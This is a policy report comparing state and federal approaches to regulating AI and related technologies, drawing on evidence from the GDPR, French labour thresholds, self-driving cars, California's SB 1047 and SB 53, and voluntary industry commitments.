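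| Tools covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that make a decision without human involvement |
| Notice before use | A prominent public notice is enough | A detailed notice, no later than when the business collects the data |
| Means of challenge | Correction of wrong data and human review, where commercially reasonable | A chance to opt out or to appeal to a person, with some exceptions |

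A company can obey both states' rules despite these differences. A lender could give every applicant California's detailed notice and then send Colorado's explanation to anyone it rejected. Much of the preparation is also the same for both states, such as listing automated tools and training staff to review the tools' decisions.

But neither state is stricter on every point. Colorado covers more organisations and more tools, while California requires more information in advance. A company that follows the stricter rule on each point would give California's notices even for tools that only Colorado covers, which neither state requires. To avoid this, it must run two systems. This cost comes from the differences between the laws, and it would grow if more states chose their own definitions. The two states could remove much of it by accepting each other's notices.

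Businesses have made some complaints of this kind about Colorado's draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the draft differs unnecessarily from similar federal and state rules. For example, companies would have to name each source of the personal data they used, while Colorado's own privacy law requires only categories.

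Most of the Chamber's other objections concern how demanding the rules are. It opposes presuming that a tool influenced a decision whenever the decision matches the tool's output, since a careful reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. It also wants at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules appear. These may be good reasons to change the draft, but they would apply equally to a federal rule with the same wording. The Chamber also complains that the state didn't estimate what compliance would cost businesses. An estimate would be more useful if it separated the cost of the rules themselves from the cost of their differing from California's.

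### Self-driving cars in strict and permissive states

Self-driving cars are one test of whether strict state rules push a technology out. Arizona welcomed them with few rules, while California requires permits from its motor vehicle department for testing and deployment, and a separate permit from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. California did not let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023.

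Permissive rules probably helped Arizona get Waymo's service first. But strict rules did not keep Waymo out of California, where it opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. Nevada legislated before either state but did not get a comparable service first. Population, weather and distance from a company's engineers also influence where it starts, so simply comparing states' fleets would not isolate the effect of the law.

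Waymo's expansion is better evidence about whether the two states' rules conflict. It ran the same service under both sets of rules, so they were different but compatible. In October 2023, California used its separate authority to suspend the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Under a uniform national permit, Cruise would not have faced that state's decision, but Californians would have had to rely on a federal regulator to act.

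State rules have been a bigger obstacle for trucks. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, when California still prohibited driverless heavy trucks on its public roads, however carefully they drove. A company can run driverless trucks within Texas, as Aurora did, but not from Texas to Los Angeles until both states permit it.

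## Did regulation, or the lack of a national law, hold back innovation?

Some of the best evidence that rules can reduce innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union (EU) privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Companies need a legal basis to use personal data, and for online tracking that is usually the person's consent. People can ask a company to show them, correct or delete the data it holds about them. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

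The GDPR is a single privacy law for the whole EU. If it reduced innovation, its requirements were probably the cause, rather than differences between national laws.

### Investment, apps and advertising under the GDPR

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared how the number of deals changed in the EU and in the United States, so anything that affected both places equally would cancel out. Monthly EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from INFORMS, which published the study. For ventures that depended more on data, the fall was about 31 percent.

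Testing the innovation-cost argument requires this kind of comparison, and the effect is large. The comparison may overstate Europe's loss, because an investor who chose a company in Boston over one in Berlin would lower the European count and raise the American one. But the three economists found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, excluding the United States.

The data end less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six months. Jia suggested that some investors hesitated because they did not know how national authorities would enforce the law, and such uncertainty can fade. Some effects may have lasted longer. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors also became less likely to lead investments in European ventures or to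 invest in them alone.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent.

The apps that disappeared had few users. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. The groups of apps launched after the GDPR had 45.3 percent less use, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier groups at the same age. That is almost as large as the fall in the number of new apps, so the apps that never launched would probably have been about as popular as the ones that did. If developers could predict which apps would fail, a costly rule would mostly prevent failures, and use would have fallen much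 less than the number of new apps.

They then simulated an app store in which new apps stayed that scarce for years. Consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, was 32 percent lower. The loss was 17.5 percent if developers could partly predict success, and about 13 percent if apps were much closer substitutes. All three figures are long-run projections, not losses that users had already suffered.

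Janßen and colleagues had no control group because the GDPR applies to any developer with European users, wherever the developer is based. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused apps to disappear.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google's own policies, rather than the GDPR, caused the fall in the number of apps in its store. Google had announced in 2017 that it would remove apps without proper privacy policies and require apps to support newer versions of Android. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way.

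Janßen and colleagues noted that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that did not. But Google was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the GDPR or Google's removals could explain this pattern. Their finding about new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. Of the 650 German app developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, though by how much is uncertain.

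Janßen and colleagues compared this cost with the value of the privacy people gained. They estimated that each user would eventually lose $28.74 a year in consumer surplus. On the benefit side, the average app requested fewer sensitive permissions, down from 1.42 to 1.32. With 45 apps per person and a value of up to $2.50 for each permission avoided, the benefit is at most 45 × 0.10 × $2.50, or $11.25 a year. With the lowest value they considered, it is $1.13.

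The estimates of the loss and the benefit are both weak. Janßen and colleagues needed to estimate how users respond to price to express the loss in dollars, but they had little confidence in that estimate. The benefit estimate covers only the permissions that apps request, and leaves out the right to have data deleted and any reduction in data breaches.

The GDPR did less damage to one established online advertising company than the law's critics might have expected. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2022) used data from this company, which tracks visitors to travel websites and shows them advertisements. Under the GDPR, the company observed 12.5 percent fewer cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser, because some people refused to be tracked.

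The remaining visitors were 8 percent more trackable. Before the GDPR, people who wanted privacy often deleted their cookies, so one person could look like several new visitors. Once those people could opt out, the remaining data became more reliable, and advertisers offered more for each visitor. The company's advertising revenue appeared to fall, but the change was not statistically significant.

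This covers only one company in one industry and does not include the cost of complying or the start-ups that never opened. But the opt-outs are relevant to how much people value privacy. Janßen and colleagues found no evidence in people's choice of apps that they valued privacy, whereas many visitors to these travel sites refused tracking when the law gave them the chance.

### The fifty-employee threshold in France

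When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to avoid comparing whole countries, which differ in too many ways.

Aghion and colleagues found that companies with just under 50 employees were much less likely to innovate. These companies might have differed from others for some unrelated reason, so Aghion's team also looked at what happened when a company's export markets grew. Companies generally responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They seem to have been avoiding growth that would bring them under the rules.

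Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower France's annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They estimated the loss to society at 2.2 percent of consumption at least, but did not count the benefits to employees, such as safer workplaces or a say in company decisions.

The harm was also limited to incremental patents and did not extend to radical innovation, perhaps because a company that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees has less reason to worry about crossing that threshold. Aghion and colleagues cite contrasting work on other labour laws by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in American states that gave employees stronger protection against dismissal.

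Exempting small businesses protects them from the cost of fifty state laws, but the French evidence suggests that it also gives them a reason to stay small. Legislators can reduce this effect by adding duties gradually as a business grows, so that hiring one more employee or earning one more dollar doesn't bring a large new cost.

### Why forecasts of compliance costs miss

Legislators have to decide on a rule before anyone knows what it will cost. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) checked how well regulators had predicted the costs of 25 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. They used the regulators' own forecasts, since an industry that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it.

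| What regulators forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them, partly because companies find cheaper ways to comply. When Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, some in the industry predicted costs as high as $1,500 a ton. By 1999, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. The equipment that removes sulphur worked better than expected, and plants learned to burn more low-sulphur coal in old boilers.

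Officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers found ways to adapt and destroyed three.

But the total cost of a rule can also be low because companies don't fully follow it. After regulators limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, the industry spent far less than the regulators had forecast, mainly because many companies did not fully comply, and workers got less protection as a result. Regulators may also misjudge what would have happened without the rule. For example, railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper and would have cut sulphur emissions by about two million tons anyway.

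Regulators can also underestimate costs, for example by leaving out the short-term disruption of changing equipment or counting on a technology that never becomes practical. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators overestimated the cost per unit in six of seven cases involving California and foreign rules. For the two federal agencies that wrote most of the other rules, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common.

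*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 later studies of 13 federal environmental rules. For almost 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in ways substantially different from what regulators had expected. Forecasts of what a new AI law will cost therefore deserve some scepticism, particularly if they assume that companies will keep working as they do now.

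Harrington and colleagues compared direct costs, such as equipment and operating expenses. They left out discouraged investment and slower innovation because nobody had reliable estimates of either for individual rules. Their research therefore does not refute the studies of the GDPR, since a rule can cost existing companies less than they feared and still stop a new company from opening.

### Would the 2017 vehicle bills have saved many lives?

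The innovation-cost argument is most serious when the delayed product could save lives. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer made this case about self-driving cars in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, April 2026). They noted that more than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, after Congress failed to pass the two vehicle bills of 2017. They accepted that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but argued that introducing the cars earlier and in more places "would have saved many lives".

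The evidence that the cars are safer is now good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles in five areas with no one at the wheel. It compared its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58) and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag opened (about 78 instead of 435).

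These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, counted only crashes serious enough for police to record. It attributed 64 such crashes to Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles.

Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped, so the results may not apply to a country road in winter. The effect on deaths is also harder to measure than the effect on injuries. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few to tell whether a difference in Waymo's record is due to chance.

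Congress did not have this evidence in 2017. According to Frazier and Thierer, it was already clear then that self-driving cars were safer than the average driver in many settings. But Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020.

The number of lives saved depends on three things: how many people die on the roads, what share of miles the new cars drive, and how much safer they are. If about 40,000 people die each year, and self-driving cars drive 1 percent of all miles and cut deaths by 80 percent, then they save:

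40,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 320 lives a year

If the bills had passed and the share of miles had risen steadily from zero at the start of 2018 to 1 percent at the end of 2024, the average share would have been 0.5 percent. The cars would have saved about 1,100 of the 278,000 people who died. That is many lives, though it is 0.4 percent of the total that Frazier and Thierer cite.

Even this assumes very fast growth. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 1 percent is 33 billion miles. That is more than 120 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered in total by June 2026.

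The law was probably not the main thing preventing such growth. Companies could already use ordinary cars in permissive states such as Arizona. The industry's own association counted 26 states with laws on deploying the cars, so companies could have started in many more places than they did, although Frazier and Thierer complain that only ten cities have authorised the cars.

Technology and money also held back self-driving car companies. A company had to map each city and show that its software could handle local streets, while paying for vehicles, sensors and support staff long before it made a profit. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

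Supporters of the bills can reply that a national law would have made investors more patient, because they could have counted on a national market. Existing law also delayed some designs, such as Zoox's vehicles without manual controls. Passing the bills might therefore have saved some lives, but it could not have made up for the software that had yet to be developed.

The argument for not waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect is still strong. If they drove 1 percent of miles and an early version were 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would save 80 lives a year. If regulators waited five years for a version that was 80 percent safer, 400 more people would die during the delay.

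Even an early version that was 20 percent more dangerous than human drivers might be worthwhile if companies learned from it. It would kill 80 more people a year, but it would save lives overall if it shortened the five-year wait for the safer version by more than a year. That depends on whether companies learn that much faster from driving on public roads than from simulations and tests with a safety driver. The calculation also leaves out that the people killed by the early version would not be the people saved by the later one. A bad crash can also slow progress, as it did for Cruise in 2023.

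### Predictions about California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 led to some of the most specific predictions about an AI law. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, be able to shut it down completely, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster, and the state attorney general could have sued them.

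Opponents made at least three predictions that events could test:

- OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.
- Meta said that it would endanger the open models that start-ups and small businesses relied on, because developers would be afraid to release them.
- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that it would harm small developers and university researchers as well as open models.

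Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so these predictions were never tested. He objected that the bill singled out large models even when people used them for harmless purposes. He set up a group to advise on a replacement, and Li was one of its three leaders.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the group's report. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that trains a model above the same computing threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its yearly revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

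New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, then signed it that December. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so most of the evidence so far has to come from California.

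Despite fears that AI developers would leave California, no leading developer is known to have left because of SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters there. The main developers have also continued to offer their new models to Californians, though companies do sometimes withhold products and blame regulation. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release a new AI model in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable.

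The example of open models shows how hard it is to identify a law's effect. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, because of the risks of very advanced AI. If SB 1047 had been in force, its opponents could easily have blamed it for Meta's caution.

Investment did not collapse either. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office cited figures showing that more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024 had gone to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. Investors therefore kept funding California companies in the year SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. Spending on AI has continued to grow since SB 53 took effect, though it might have grown faster without the law.

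SB 53 also seems to have been manageable for the largest developers. Anthropic supported the bill and published its plan before the deadline. Several companies had already written similar plans, so the law partly required them to continue what they were doing. The maximum fine is small for a company that spends billions of dollars a year, and most start-ups do not train models large enough to be covered.

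This record counts against the claim that any state law on advanced AI would drive the industry away. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047 itself, because that bill's audits and restrictions on release would have cost more and could have delayed a model. Opponents can fairly say that their warnings helped produce a milder law. The predictions of SB 1047's supporters are also hard to test. No AI model is known to have caused a disaster of the size the bill described in the year after the veto, but one year without a rare event does not show that the risk was small.

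Jia, Jin and Wagman compared Europe with the United States, but comparing California with other states would not work well for SB 53. The law also applies to a Texas developer that offers an advanced model to Californians, so it could reduce investment in both states at once. Researchers might learn more from the method Aghion and colleagues used in France. If SB 53 discourages growth, some developers should stop just short of $500 million in revenue or 10²⁶ operations. But so few companies are near either threshold that it may take years to find out.

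## Did voluntary guidance change what companies did?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, which several were already doing by choice. Supporters of voluntary guidance want rules to develop this way, with companies trying different practices, everyone learning which ones are useful, and legislators then writing a rule that companies know how to follow. An agency can also revise guidance faster than Congress can amend a law, and companies know more about their products than the agency does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) adds that a company with no legal duty can pursue goals other than reducing its legal risk, and can follow the same practices in several countries.

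But companies may not change what they do if breaking a promise carries no penalty. Federal officials have tried voluntary guidance for online privacy, self-driving cars and AI, and the differences in the results help explain when it works.

### Privacy policies on the early web

In 1997 President Clinton gave officials a year to encourage industry to adopt privacy codes. In March 1998 forty staff members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) searched 1,402 commercial websites to find out whether self-regulation was protecting people's privacy. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998) reported in *Privacy Online* that 92 percent of the 674 sites in the main sample collected personal information. Only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it, even though the staff counted an invitation to join a mailing list as a disclosure. About 2 percent had a full privacy policy.

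Of 212 children's sites, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one four months later, according to the FTC's July 1999 testimony. For adults, the FTC gave industry more time but warned that it might need new powers if self-regulation stayed weak.

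Disclosures then became much more common. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) compared the 1998 results with a 1999 survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University and a new FTC survey of 335 randomly chosen sites and 91 of the 100 busiest.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
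| Random sample: covered all four privacy principles, at least in part | – | 10% | 20% |

The rise from 14 to 88 percent exaggerates the change, because the 1998 sample included consumer sites of every size, while the later samples included only busy sites. The figures for the busiest sites, which are easier to compare, also rose.

The four principles were that a site should tell people what it does with their data, give them a choice about other uses, let them see and correct the data, and keep it secure. In 2000, only 41 percent of the random sample met the FTC's standard for even the first two, notice and choice. Some sites promised not to share data without consent, then got that consent through a pre-ticked box at the end of a form. Industry's main method of enforcement was a seal that a site could display if it followed certain rules and accepted monitoring. Only 8 percent of the random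 sample had one, compared with 45 percent of the busiest sites.

The FTC concluded that most companies would not follow the industry's leaders by choice, and it voted 3–2 to recommend a privacy law. Orson Swindle, one of the five commissioners, called its report, *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, "embarrassingly flawed" in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* (Swindle, 2000). In his dissent to the report, he objected that by the majority's standard "no numbers can ever be high enough". He had a good point about letting people see their data, because the FTC's own advisory committee could not agree on which data that should include. He also thought offering choice was harder than it looked. But neither difficulty explains why 45 percent of the sites that collected identifying data failed the test for notice, which they could pass by posting a policy that said something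 about what they collected, how they used it and whether they shared it.

In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the agency's request for a law. The FTC quoted him as saying it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". He pledged instead to enforce companies' privacy promises, which the FTC could do because breaking a published policy may count as deception. A voluntary policy therefore became partly binding once a company posted it. This also gave companies a reason to promise little, and many reserved the right to change their policies later.

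The surveys can't show how much of the improvement was truly voluntary. Companies wanted to reassure shoppers, but they also knew the FTC was counting their policies and might ask Congress to act.

### Safety assessments for self-driving cars

NHTSA's 2017 guidance asked developers of self-driving cars to publish an assessment of how they dealt with 12 safety topics. Only Waymo did so at first. Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* compared Waymo's document to a "marketing brochure".

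The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, reported that 16 companies had submitted assessments by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. It found that the assessments varied considerably in what they covered and in how much detail. It blamed this on the system being voluntary, and on NHTSA giving only brief instructions and not evaluating what companies sent.

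More companies took part later. In August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies and named nine others whose links no longer worked. Tesla was not among them, although it had begun a robotaxi service in Texas in 2025. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, called the voluntary approach "highly effective" and pointed to nearly 30 published assessments. That number measures participation, not safety. According to a 2025 NHTSA notice, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wanted the assessments to continue but objected that companies were not asked how they would share data that could be used to check their claims.

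### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone.

Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019) that the safety driver's inattention was the probable cause of Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

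Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to stay off while Uber's software was driving. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the videos unless someone reported a problem.

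Uber submitted its voluntary assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. Before it resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that alerted supervisors when the driver looked away, hired an experienced head of safety, and changed the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman.

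These were real improvements, but NHTSA's guidance probably didn't cause them. Uber was already testing under that guidance when the crash happened, and it made the changes after a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and a federal investigation. An earlier assessment might not have helped much either. On the most important problem in Tempe, the driver's attention, the guidance only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor it. A company that considered monitoring and decided against it would still have followed the guidance.

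The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, because developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and it thought voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. The lack of agreement is a fair reason not to evaluate the assessments but a weaker reason not to require them, since a regulator could have learned what a sensible standard might contain by reading 62 of them.

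NTSB recommendations are voluntary for companies. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the board asked makers of partly automated cars to stop drivers from using the automation on unsuitable roads. Sumwalt testified that five manufacturers described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to its system because the driver decides where to use it. In March 2019, another Tesla was in a fatal crash in Florida in very similar circumstances.

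### Mandatory crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. Until then, its sources of timely crash reports were "limited and generally inconsistent", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The reports NHTSA already required from manufacturers came only every three months, included a death only if someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify cars with automated systems, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

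The first results, published in June 2022, showed that in a little over ten months companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 in Teslas, and another 130 involving automated driving systems. The voluntary assessments could not have revealed this because they described companies' safety plans rather than what happened on the road.

The totals are still a poor way to compare companies. Tesla had far more cars with these systems than most rivals, and its cars sent it crash data automatically. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash. The order is useful mainly because it lets investigators learn about individual crashes soon enough to follow them up, as they did with Avride in 2026.

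Companies sometimes leave important facts out of compulsory reports too. Cruise's first reports on its October 2023 crash in San Francisco did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. But the order requiring those reports let NHTSA seek a penalty, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million.

NHTSA has since relaxed the order. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA had found that its own follow-up often began several days after a report, so the one-day deadline did not justify making staff available every weekend. Companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing, or file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. NHTSA expected these and other changes to cut companies' reporting time from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.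 The order runs until April 2028, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent.

This history counts against the claim that only voluntary guidance can keep up with technology. NHTSA amended the compulsory order three times between 2021 and 2025, partly in response to companies' complaints, but did not supplement its voluntary guidance in those years. But the order was unusually easy to amend, because NHTSA issued it under an existing power to demand information. A binding standard for how well the software drives would take much longer to write and revise.

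### When self-regulation works

The chemical industry provides one of the best-known tests of self-regulation. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public, but in the early years they faced no outside inspection and no real penalty for falling short.

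In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the voluntary programme with other chemical companies. The comparison depended on pollution figures that federal law required plants to report. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could use membership to improve their reputation without doing the work membership required.

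A simple condition shows why penalties and checks matter. Let *c* be the cost of keeping a promise and *b* the benefit the company gets from keeping it, such as more sales. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a breach, and *L* what the company then loses. Keeping the promise pays if:

*c* < *b* + *pL*

If nobody checks, the chance of being caught breaking a promise (*p*) is close to zero, and a company that cares only about profit will keep only the promises that benefit it anyway. Outside inspections raise *p*, and fines or expulsion raise the loss from being caught (*L*). The threat of a new law also gives companies something to lose, but the law would apply to the whole industry, so each company may hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. The threat works better when a regulator publishes each company's results.

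This fits the FTC's surveys. Posting a privacy disclosure costs little, and many more sites did that than covered all four principles. Landesberg and colleagues also described a case where enforcement seems to have helped. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry body, had a system for enforcing its guidelines on advertisers. Over many years it had achieved very high compliance in older media, but it had not yet done so online.

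### The White House AI commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights and label AI-generated images and sound. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

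Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, though it had also had the least time. The results varied as much between commitments as between companies:

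| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92 percent on average |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 percent on average |
| Protecting model weights | 17 percent on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 companies |

The score for labelling is too high because companies that made no images or sound received full marks. The eight companies that did averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 22.9 percent in their detailed results and 17 percent in their summary. The individual scores they report fit the lower figure.

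A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have done more than its score suggests. This matters most for security, where publishing details can help an attacker. But three companies published enough to earn two of the three points for protecting weights, which suggests that others could have disclosed more without revealing much that would help an attacker.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not compare each company's conduct with its conduct before 2023 or with that of companies that had signed nothing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. All the companies reported their models' abilities, but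 they had a reason to do so without the commitments, because it advertises the models.

Some promises were too vague to test. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes the sexual exploitation of children harder to detect. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what each type of company must do and what would count as proof.

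There is some evidence that companies changed what they did. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a government institute examine their models for risks, which they had not done before the commitments. But only two of the 16 companies signed such agreements.

### Company safety policies

Several AI companies also wrote policies on what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments they would do the same. Under a typical policy, a company tests its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and strengthens its safeguards if a model crosses a threshold.

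These policies have sometimes affected decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed such a threshold. This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a promise, because the safeguards cost money and no American law required them.

Anthropic had also committed to pausing if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, but it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Dario Amodei later argued that a company loses ground if it slows down alone, which helps to explain why such a promise is hard to keep. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

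The policy may still have had an effect in the years before the withdrawal. But a pause would burden a leading company far more than extra security for one model, and the company could drop the commitment before it ever had to pause. SB 53 was already in force at the time of the withdrawal, but it lets large developers change much of what their safety plans contain.

### The accord of September 2026

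On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

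These promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because they have dates and an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. The auditors could supply the independent checks that Responsible Care lacked in its early years. How useful they are will depend on what they can see, whom they report to and whether anyone publishes the results. One weakness of the timetable is that the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist.

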